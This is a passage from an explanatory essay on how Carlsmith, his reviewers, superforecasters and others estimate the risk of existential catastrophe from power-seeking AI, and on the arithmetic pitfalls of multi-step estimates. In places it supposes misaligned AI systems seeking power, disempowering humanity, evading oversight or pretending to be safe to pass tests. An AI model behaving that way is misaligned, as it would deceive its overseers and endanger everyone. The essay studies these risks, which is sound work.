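| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives incentives 80% because planning and strategic awareness would help with many tasks people want done, and because training might produce both even if nobody intended it. His main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do those tasks instead.

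He found alignment difficulty harder to judge. He expects it to be very hard to build a capable system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems for their behavior without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But the premise covers only the circumstances a system would actually encounter. Developers could restrict its abilities, monitor it, and train it heavily against any power-seeking they can see. Testing would probably expose many problems before release. A system might pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it.

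Carlsmith gives high-impact failures a 65% chance if unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use, because he thinks some would probably do great damage. He doesn't go higher because smaller accidents would probably come first, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith notes that societies have held back from some technologies, such as human cloning, and that accidents led countries to use less nuclear power, but governments have known about climate change for decades and have not solved it. He settles on 40% for disempowerment and 95% for catastrophe, though he says he had not thought about the 95% very much. Someone could reject the catastrophe premise by arguing that the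 AI systems in charge would create a good future, but he doubts that intelligent systems would come to share good values just because those values are right.

### Why the premises need not be independent

The rule for the probability of two claims together extends to six:

P(all six premises) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

This holds for any six claims, however closely related. Carlsmith can therefore multiply his credences even though his premises are correlated, as long as each credence assumes the earlier premises are true.

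In an appendix, Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty 35% if APS systems are feasible and it is unknown whether people have strong incentives to build them. If the incentives are strong, he raises this to 40%, because people are then more willing to deploy something unsafe. Since he gives strong incentives 80%, his figures imply a 15% chance of alignment difficulty without strong incentives (80% of 40% plus 20% of 15% is 35%). Multiplying the 80% by 35% instead of 40% would therefore have been a small mistake, giving 28% rather than 32%.

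The mistake can be larger at later stages. Suppose the world's institutions are equally likely to be competent or careless. Competent institutions have a 40% chance of letting a trillion-dollar failure happen and, if one does, a 10% chance of letting it grow into disempowerment. For careless institutions, the chances are 90% and 70%. Averaged over both kinds, the chance of a failure is 65% and the chance that it grows is 40%, the same as Carlsmith's credences for these two stages. Multiplying these averages gives 26%, but the correct probability of both stages is 33.5%, because a trillion-dollar failure is evidence that the institutions are careless, which raises the chance of disempowerment from 40% to about 52%. Someone who pictured the failure in a world otherwise like today's would miss this evidence.

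### Carlsmith's cautions about the product

Carlsmith lists this difficulty of imagining that earlier premises have come true among the biases of many-step estimates. He also lists the risk that extra premises can lower the total for no good reason, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. If someone added four steps to his argument that are each 99% certain but rated each at 90%, the product would drop from 5.1% to 3.4%, when it should drop only to 4.9%. Critics call these errors the multiple stage fallacy.

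But Carlsmith also points out that a short argument can hide necessary steps, so someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover directly may not notice how many things have to happen first. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment difficulty, and 20% to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe by disempowering people. He reports the product as about 5%, like the original.

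Before rounding, the product of the three premises is 4.6%, which is slightly too low to be consistent with the original 5.1%. Every future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, and the three also allow for catastrophes in a world without strong incentives. The three should therefore be at least as probable as the six, which would require a final credence of about 23% instead of 20%. The discrepancy is tiny compared with Carlsmith's uncertainty, and he says the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

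Carlsmith also treats the product of his credences in the six premises as a lower bound on his credence in a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, since one could happen even if some of the premises were false. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. The total still leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power and those caused by misaligned systems that don't seek power. But this bound depends on his credences in the premises, so it doesn't show that the risk is at least 5%.

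Two more general doubts made Carlsmith cautious in the other direction. The argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences but found this difficult.

The product is also very sensitive to the individual credences. It would have been 12% if Carlsmith had raised each of the first five by ten percentage points, and 1.8% if he had lowered each by ten. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

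In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he had become more worried about timelines, alignment or something else.

### Twelve reviewers

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, gave their own estimates for the argument. Their overall probabilities ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest came from Nate Soares, who thought the many-step structure made the estimate too low.

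Some large disagreements came from moderate differences on a few premises. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same credences as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but lower ones for timelines (25%), disempowerment (20%) and catastrophe (50%). Each of these three is at most about two and a half times lower than Carlsmith's figure, but together they make Aschenbrenner's total ten times lower, at 0.5%.

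The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, largely because he put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. Because the argument requires all six premises to be true, one very low estimate is enough to make the total very low. Combining Thorstad's figure for alignment difficulty with Carlsmith's figures for the other five premises gives about 0.01%.

Thorstad (2026) gives a fuller version of his objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek certain things, including power, because they help with almost any goal. He argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong form of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. If he is right, people should be less confident in the premise that misaligned systems would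 seek power on a dangerous scale. But a claim can be true even if nobody has given a good argument for it, so a credence as low as 0.1% in that premise needs positive reasons for thinking it false.

Daniel Kokotajlo's credences in the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall credence in existential catastrophe by 2070 was 65%. The two figures can be consistent, because the 65% may include catastrophes that do not satisfy all six premises. He also worried that many-step estimates come out too low, which is a separate reason for going above the product.

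### The superforecasters' credences

Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 of them assessed the premises independently. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then put the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them and the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts on each question.

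Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compared the final medians with his original credences.

| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecaster median, September 2022 | Superforecaster median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
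| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability, as stated | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises higher probabilities than he did, and the last three much lower ones. Their medians still imply a similar probability that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage, about 10% compared with 13.5% from his credences. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the chance of existential catastrophe given damage on that scale, which is 38% on Carlsmith's credences and 2% on the superforecasters' medians.

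Part of this gap may come from disagreement about which futures are good. Carlsmith was 95% confident that it would be an existential catastrophe if almost everyone permanently lost power to AI systems, while the panel's median was 40%. A low number here could also come from expecting people to live well under AI rule. If the panel had accepted his 95%, the product of its estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%. If it had instead accepted his 40% for the premise that this loss of power would happen, the product would have risen to 1.7%, so the disagreement over that premise matters more.

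The medians also don't show how widely the panel disagreed. In September 2022, the forecasters' credences for disempowerment ranged from zero to 70%, and their stated overall probabilities from zero to 15%.

### Three answers from one panel

The superforecasters also answered questions that did not use Carlsmith's premises. Their median probability of AGI was 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future potential by 2200. Multiplying the 40% probability of AGI by 2070 by this 6% gives 2.4%.

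| Way of reaching the answer | Event and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the medians for the six premises | All six premises true by 2070 | 0.2% |
| Take the median of the stated overall probabilities | Roughly the same event, by 2070 | 1% |
| Multiply the medians for AGI and for later catastrophe | AGI by 2070, then catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 | 2.4% |

The 0.2% and 1% figures both use a 2070 deadline, so the deadline can't explain the difference. The definitions are also nearly the same, though some forecasters may have included catastrophes outside the six premises in their overall figure. The remaining possible explanations are the use of medians and any forecasters whose overall answers did not match the product of their own probabilities for the six premises.

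Multiplying medians can give a probability that almost nobody on the panel holds. Suppose three people judge an event with two stages. Anna gives the stages 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Carla gives both 10%. The median for each stage is 10%, so the product is 1%, but Anna and Ben both put the whole event at 9%. If Carla instead gives both stages 90%, the medians multiply to 81%, while the median for the whole event is still 9%. The product of medians can therefore be too low or too high, depending on which people give high probabilities to which stages.

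The product of the superforecasters' medians was above their stated overall median in September 2022 and below it in May 2023. The individual forecasts from September are public, so the two causes can be separated for that month. Among the 20 people who answered all six questions, the median of their individual products is about 0.14%. Multiplying the median for each premise instead gives 0.9%, more than six times as much.

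Some forecasters' overall answers were also far from their own products. One gave 15% overall, but their six credences multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5% with a product of 0.007%. Good Judgment had asked in its survey whether people's direct estimates differed from their products, out of concern that multiplying many steps gives too low a number. A forecaster who shares this concern has reason to trust the direct estimate more, but when the gap is this large, at least one of the answers needs more thought, unless most of the risk comes from scenarios outside the premises. In May 2023 the stated figure was five times the product of the medians, and the medians alone do not show how much of the difference came from aggregation and how much from gaps like these.

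The choice of median over mean also matters. Of the 18 people who gave a single overall number in September 2022, five said 5% or more, and most of the others said less than 1%. The median was 0.3%, but the mean was 2.6%. Someone who thought each forecaster equally likely to be right should use the mean, while someone who thought the highest answers were probably careless would have a reason to prefer the median.

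The difference between 1% and 2.4% depends on the definitions and deadlines. The panel gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. An APS system has to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, so the bar is lower, though Carlsmith questions whether it is low enough to explain so large a gap. Switching from APS systems to AGI would by itself halve the estimate, but the conditional risk rises 4.8-fold, from 1.25% given that APS systems are feasible (1% divided by 80%) to 6% given AGI, which brings the estimate to 2.4%. The 6% figure allows up to 130 more years for the catastrophe and covers any loss of control over AGI, including routes that do not satisfy Carlsmith's premises. The survey did not ask about each change separately, so its results don't show how much of the increase comes from the extra time.

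The figure for AGI may depend heavily on the definition. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in a separate tournament on existential risk gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. Their question required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. Replacing 40% with 13% would reduce the 2.4% to 0.8%. However, the definition may not account for the whole difference, because the forecasters were different people. Anyone picturing such powerful systems would also probably put the later risk above 6%.

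### Why Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little

Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that he had moved somewhat, but not far, towards the superforecasters' estimates. The arguments in their reviews had not changed his mind much. He was unsure how much to defer to their numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. He was particularly reluctant to defer on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which he considered largely a philosophical question.

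A result that Carlsmith more or less expected should have little effect on his estimate. Suppose someone whose estimate is 10% thinks there is an 80% chance that a panel will give a lower number, and would rise to 14% if it gave a higher one. They should then fall to 9% if it gives a lower one, because their possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, have to average 10%. Carlsmith accepted this reasoning, saying that if higher numbers from the panel would have raised his estimate, lower ones had to reduce it at least somewhat.

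His reliance on the written arguments is harder to defend. He acknowledged that much of the disagreement might be about how to weigh the considerations, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there. That advantage would not necessarily show in a written review, so a reader who found nothing new in the reviews could still have a reason to move towards the forecasters' numbers. In 2021 he had also warned that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were selected for being worried about it. Forecasters from outside that circle are a useful check on that bias, provided they have thought carefully about the question.

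### Newer figures

These estimates are old. Carlsmith published his six credences in April 2021, and the superforecasters gave their first answers about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A reader who is now certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can divide each overall estimate by its timelines credence, which raises Carlsmith's 5.1% to 7.9% and the panel's stated 1% to 1.25%. But this keeps the other credences fixed, even though early arrival would leave people less time to learn how to control APS systems before they are widely used, and more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

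In November 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This is consistent with his 2022 estimate of more than 10%, but it has no deadline, is not limited to power-seeking, and comes without credences for the six premises, so it could fit very different views about any one of them.

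## Counting ways to survive instead of steps to disaster

In Carlsmith's method, catastrophe requires everything on a list to happen. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought instead that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Three philosophers have also started from survival, but they describe four ways to achieve it, any one of which would be enough. The choice of list affects the final probability because people rarely give any single item a probability close to zero or one.

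### Soares's 77%

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put his own numbers into Carlsmith's three-premise version. He gave about 85% to APS systems being feasible by 2070, 95% to alignment being difficult, and 95% to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe, which multiply to about 77%. Most of the other 23% came from the chance that AI would take longer than he expected.

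He then estimated the six premises, guessing that the longer list would lower his answer. It did.

| Claim | Soares, three premises | Soares, six premises |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 85% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build them | not listed | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 95% | 90% |
| Misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% × 95% × 100% = 90% |
| Product | 77% | 69% |

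The two products should be equal, because the only premise missing from the short list is incentives, which he gave 100%. About half of the gap comes from splitting the last claim into three. The other half arises because he gave alignment difficulty a lower number the second time. He had said he was choosing the numbers off the cuff.

Soares thinks arguments with many steps produce low probabilities because people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step. If they give each step about 50%, an argument with n steps ends up near 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. But Carlsmith's three-premise version gave almost the same answer, whereas giving each premise about 50% would have made the answer eight times higher with three premises than with six. Carlsmith considered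 this a weak check.

The number of steps can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Three premises at 50% give only 12.5%, and reaching 77% takes an average of about 92% per premise. Soares reached 77% because he disagreed with Carlsmith about AI. He expected few systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so there would rarely be a warning. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got. For example, he predicted that the coronavirus pandemic would not lead to a worldwide end to experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

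In replies published alongside the review, Carlsmith said he thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it could well lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. He pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. But he had some sympathy with the point about warnings, and was considering raising his probability of disempowerment given a trillion-dollar failure.

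### Whether survival has many requirements

Carlsmith had also restated his argument to say that humanity survives if any one of his original premises is false. Soares objected that this is the same argument. Someone who gives each of six ways to survive a 50% chance will conclude that humanity has a 63 in 64 chance of surviving, which leaves the same 1.6% chance of disaster.

Soares wanted Carlsmith to also list what survival requires. In his example, it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares made these numbers up to show the form of the argument, not as his own estimates. But anyone who found both this 22.5% and Carlsmith's 5% chance of disaster reasonable would have a problem, because that leaves about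 72% for futures in which humanity neither survives nor meets disaster.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity is sure to survive when all three conditions hold, a 20% chance of survival when at least one fails raises its overall chance from 22.5% to 38%.

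He also argued that some claims do have many requirements. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is right only if every part comes true, so multiplying the probabilities is the proper way to see how improbable it is. He thought AI risk involved at least two separate questions, whether advanced AI arrives and whether it then kills everyone. Soares agreed that some arguments have one structure and some the other, but maintained that survival is the outcome with many requirements.

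Both descriptions can be correct, one for a single developer and the other for the world as a whole. Imagine ten developers, each with a system that could destroy humanity and two independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time. Each developer causes a disaster only if both its safeguards fail, which has a 1% chance. But humanity survives only if all ten developers avoid disaster, which has about a 90% chance. An analyst who considered only one developer would put the risk at 1% instead of almost 10%. So Soares's point is strongest if many groups will be able to build dangerous systems, and weaker if the first safe system can stop the others.

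### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares was applying an idea Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. He listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee, and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, or no more than about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and his chance of the nomination was 75% on prediction markets, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's numbers.

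The fallacy combines three errors, which need different corrections. One is treating an optional step as required. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. Removing that stage doubles Silver's forecast from 1.6% to 3.1%. This error is probably small in Carlsmith's estimate, since he would add only a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen even if one of his premises were false. Soares thought such catastrophes added more, mainly because people might deploy a dangerous system by accident.

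Another error, which Yudkowsky considers the most important, is to judge a later step without updating enough on the earlier ones. Silver probably imagined the Trump of 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring, when he should have imagined a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times. Forecasters who know they should assume the earlier steps have happened can still make this mistake, because supposing that something surprising has happened changes people's beliefs less than seeing it happen.

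The comparison with the markets somewhat exaggerates Silver's mistake. By March, traders knew how Trump had won and who was still running against him, while Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might get that far. Even if we replace his 25% for the last two stages with the market's 75%, the original forecast rises only to 4.7%.

The remaining error is reluctance to give extreme probabilities. The last two stages need probabilities of roughly 80% and 90% to multiply to about 75%, and Arbital points out that such figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially unwilling to use them. A sceptic can exploit this by adding stages until the product is as low as they like. Merging steps reduces this error, but it doesn't help someone who has left out a route or failed to update.

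Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid the method altogether. A single forecast is weak evidence for that advice, because someone who gives each of fifty events a 2% chance should expect about one of them to happen.

### In defence of multiplying

The product rule holds for any number of steps, so any error has to come from the list of steps or from the probabilities people give them.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method against Yudkowsky, who had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he saw no significant alternative to his main route. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add unnecessary obstacles. But he admitted that an early version had so many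 categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies often estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as those from visiting a website to buying something, and he says that estimating each step works much better than guessing the total. But a company can count how many of last month's visitors went from each page to the next. Everyone it counts at the fourth step has passed the first three, so the rate for that step already takes the earlier ones into account. No one has similar counts for civilisations that build advanced AI, so Kaufman's example supports the arithmetic more than it supports anyone's ability to estimate the inputs.

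### Correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

*Multiple stages of fallacy*, a 2023 LessWrong post, examines whether people update too little between steps. It converts the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave to his six premises into log-odds and calculates the correlation for each pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 are positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too.

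If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the chance of two or fewer negatives would be 0.4%. The post's author warns readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The 15 correlations come from the same few reviewers, so they aren't independent, and the author doubts that the post would have included them if they had pointed the other way. The analysis also leaves out one anonymous reviewer.

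The author also made Soares's answers look more uniform than they were by spreading his figures for three premises evenly over six. Soares had one of the highest estimates, so uniformly high numbers from him push the correlations upwards. Soares's review contains six separate estimates that the author could have used.

Even perfect data of this kind would not show that any reviewer had updated too little, because a reviewer can be consistently pessimistic and still have coherent credences. The correlations matter to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% to each of three steps, an optimist gives 10% to each, and the reader thinks they are equally likely to be right. The reader should start with 50% for the first step. If that step happens, the pessimist predicted it much better, so the reader should raise the weight on the pessimist's view to 90%,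 which makes the second step 82% likely. If the second step also happens, the third is 89% likely. The probability of all three is then 36%, whereas giving each step 50% would produce 12.5%.

The author thinks people neglect this kind of update more than any other. When a step you thought unlikely comes true, you learn that someone with a different view of the world predicts better than you do, even if you don't understand why. The author compares this to a trader who loses money on three different shares on three successive days and then hesitates to bet against the market on a fourth, even though each bet had its own rationale.

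### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) begins with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty, according to the paper |
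|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, and developers have talent and money to continue |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world has to agree, though each country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts to control AI create conflicts of interest |
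| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. The probability of disaster is the product of the four stories' chances of failing.

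Cappelen and colleagues explain why each layer's chance of working should be conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Suppose either of two companies could send a boat to rescue a person stranded on an island. If both send boats, it doesn't matter which company gets the credit. The useful number is the chance that the second company sends a boat when the first doesn't. Similarly, if scientific barriers would have stopped the research anyway, it doesn't matter whether a ban counts as the reason for survival.

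The answer is very sensitive to the chance given to each layer. The calculations below give all four the same chance.

| Chance that each layer works, given that the earlier ones failed | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 68% | 1% |
| 82% | 0.1% |

Someone who is 10% confident in each of the four survival stories gets a probability of disaster about ten times that of someone who is 50% confident in each, though neither is close to certain about any of them. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the stories to rule out significant risk. That conclusion depends on what counts as significant. Lowering the risk to 1% takes 68% confidence in each story, which is high for a ban on AI research but not absurd for all four. The optimist also doesn't need to be confident in every story, because 99% confidence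 in any one of them lowers the risk to 1% or less.

This method has the same structure as Carlsmith's. Disaster still requires all four layers to fail, while survival requires only one to succeed. Soares's objection therefore applies here too, since giving each layer a 50% chance of failing makes disaster look unlikely. Cappelen and colleagues note that each premise in a similar argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung can be negated to make a survival story. But the two methods differ in what readers have to defend, because calling a step towards disaster speculative lowers the probability of disaster, whereas calling a way to survive speculative raises it.

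Cappelen and colleagues want this change of emphasis because they think it puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on their paper, describes them as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save us. That may be a sensible way to plan, but assigning the burden of proof doesn't give us a prior probability of catastrophe. People have survived plenty of dangers without anyone being able to say in advance how they would.

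The table's result also depends on each layer's probability taking into account the failure of the layers before it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, where each layer has an 80% chance of working, or hard, where each has a 20% chance. Each layer then has a 50% chance on its own. But if the first layer fails, the world is probably hard, and the second layer's chance falls to 32%. The probability that all four fail is 21%, more than three times the 6% in the table. Cappelen and colleagues say that the difficulties facing the four stories are structurally independent, but some causes could still affect several layers. Intense competition between countries, for example, could prevent a ban and leave developers little time for alignment or oversight.

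Their figures also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's. They consider a period of a few thousand years, while his estimate runs only to 2070. They count extinction, a drastic long-term fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives as catastrophes. They leave out cases where AI systems hold political power but people keep a lot of personal freedom, some of which Carlsmith would include.

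Every layer is harder to trust over such a long period. Oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues defend their doubts about alignment on the same grounds, pointing out that over thousands of years even nation-states pose a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe.

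### From 31% to 2.76%

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025) combines survival stories with separate evidence. Robins had debated Liron Shapira, who runs a series of debates about AI risk. Shapira lists eleven claims and says that anyone who doesn't expect disaster must accept at least one. Robins gave probabilities to most of them, including 15% that human-level AI won't arrive by 2040, 30% that intelligence leads to moral goodness, and 20% that people can make vastly superhuman AI follow its creators' wishes. He arranged the claims in a flowchart and got a 30.63% chance of disaster.

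By using a flowchart, Robins avoids treating optional steps as required. He gives an 80% probability to the claim that people will enjoy peace once they have solved alignment. But disaster can happen either because alignment fails or because people solve it and then misuse the result. If he had multiplied the probabilities that each of his claims is false, as if disaster required every one to fail, he would have got 3.7%. The main route, in which a misaligned system tries to take over and nothing stops it, comes to about 18%. Most of the remaining 12 points must therefore come from futures in which AI is controllable or well-meaning but things still go badly.

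Robins then multiplies the 30.63% by a factor for each of three further pieces of evidence. The factors are 0.75 for humanity's long record of surviving predicted disasters, 0.2 for the low estimates of superforecasters, and 0.6 for the behaviour of AI developers and governments, who he thinks would stop if they expected AI to kill them. This gives 2.76%.

He calls these numbers Bayes factors, which here means likelihood ratios, so he should have multiplied the odds by them. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44. Multiplying by 0.09, the product of his three factors, gives odds of 0.04, or a probability of 3.8%. The mistake is modest here, but multiplying the probability by a factor of 4 in favour of disaster would have given 123%.

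It also misled one of his readers, who calculated that with these factors the final answer had to be between 0% and 9%, whatever result the flowchart gave. That limit exists only if the factors are applied to probabilities. If they are applied to odds, someone whose flowchart gave 99% would end at about 90%. The reader was right, however, that the factors largely determine the answer, since they lower Robins's estimate eightfold even when applied correctly.

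The three factors probably overlap as well. Superforecasters pay close attention to how often past predictions came true, so their low estimates may already include humanity's survival record. If they fully include it, the 0.75 should become 1, which raises the answer to 5%. Other readers questioned the factors. One pointed out that the superforecaster figure came from a group chosen for its scepticism about AI risk, and a government official thought Robins greatly overestimated how much top officials know about emerging risks. Robins acknowledged that his answer fell in the middle of the 1–5% range he had believed beforehand, and that this should make readers suspicious.

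### Adding up routes to disaster

A person could avoid long chains of steps by estimating several routes to disaster and adding their probabilities. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work on cyberattacks, engineered pandemics, loss of control, and the gradual transfer of politics and the economy to AI systems. For any two routes A and B, the rule is:

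P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is zero only if the routes exclude each other. Otherwise a plain sum double-counts the futures that contain both routes. Three routes with a 20% chance each sum to 60%, but the chance of at least one is 49% if they are independent and 20% if they always occur together. With six such routes the error is obvious, because the sum is 120% and a probability can't exceed 100%.

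Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish human extinction immediately after an AI takeover from extinction at a later date. Humanity can go extinct only once, so these probabilities can be added. They also say that the total risk is higher than their analysis covers, because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Adding a separate estimate for misuse is harder, because it could count some futures twice. In some futures where a takeover happens in 2050, a terrorist group might otherwise have used AI to cause a disaster in 2060.

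One solution is to count only the route that causes the catastrophe first. This makes the routes mutually exclusive, but each estimate then has to allow for the chance that another route causes the catastrophe earlier. People who estimate the danger of misuse usually assume that nothing else has gone wrong, so their figures will be too high for this purpose.

Long lists of routes can also make the total too high, which is the opposite of the problem with long lists of steps. Someone unwilling to give any route less than 2% will reach 40% by adding up twenty of them, or 33% by treating them as independent. If each deserved only 0.1%, the total would be about 2%.

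### How the list changes the estimate

People's estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up, even when the question stays the same. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each branch was responsible. People who saw a tree with several major branches missing moved far too little of the missing probability to the branch for all other problems, and so did experienced mechanics. People also gave a cause more total weight when the tree split it into two branches.

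Fox and Clemen (2005) call this partition dependence. In their explanation, people start by spreading probability equally over the options in front of them, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting point is 50% each with two options and 20% each with five. This may explain Soares's 1 in 2^n, since each step in a chain is a question with two answers.

A simple model shows how much this could matter for AI. Suppose a person's knowledge supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, but their stated answers fall halfway between what they know and an equal split among the listed options. Asked only whether there will be a catastrophe, they say 30%. If the list has one entry for catastrophe and four for ways to survive, they give catastrophe 15%. If it has one entry for survival and four for routes to catastrophe, they give those routes a total of 45%. The halfway assumption is invented,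 and the effect might be weaker in people who have studied the question for years, though the mechanics showed it despite their experience.

Kaufman suggests a way to catch such errors. A person who gives a 50% chance to their country going to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China is being inconsistent, unless they think it would fight both countries or neither. Someone can check their estimates of AI risk in a similar way. They can estimate the total risk, then on separate days estimate the chances of the various routes to disaster and ways to survive, and see whether the totals for disaster and survival add up to 100%.

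## Giving each premise a range of probabilities

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability and multiplied them, although he thought much higher and lower values were also reasonable. The health economist Alex Bates instead uses a range of probabilities for each premise in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for the Future Fund's 2022 contest. Its headline estimate is a 1.6% chance that an out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe, assuming that people build AGI, but averaging the same simulation's results differently gives 9.7%. Bates also concludes that we probably live in a world where this risk is below 3%.

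### From 42 answers to 5,000 products

Bates surveyed readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, where people often discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates adapted the questions from Carlsmith's premises, but dropped the timelines premise and the 2070 deadline because the contest asked about the risk once AGI exists. Bates also added a step supposing that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AGI going on to disempower almost everyone, to 97%, for strong incentives to build AGI.

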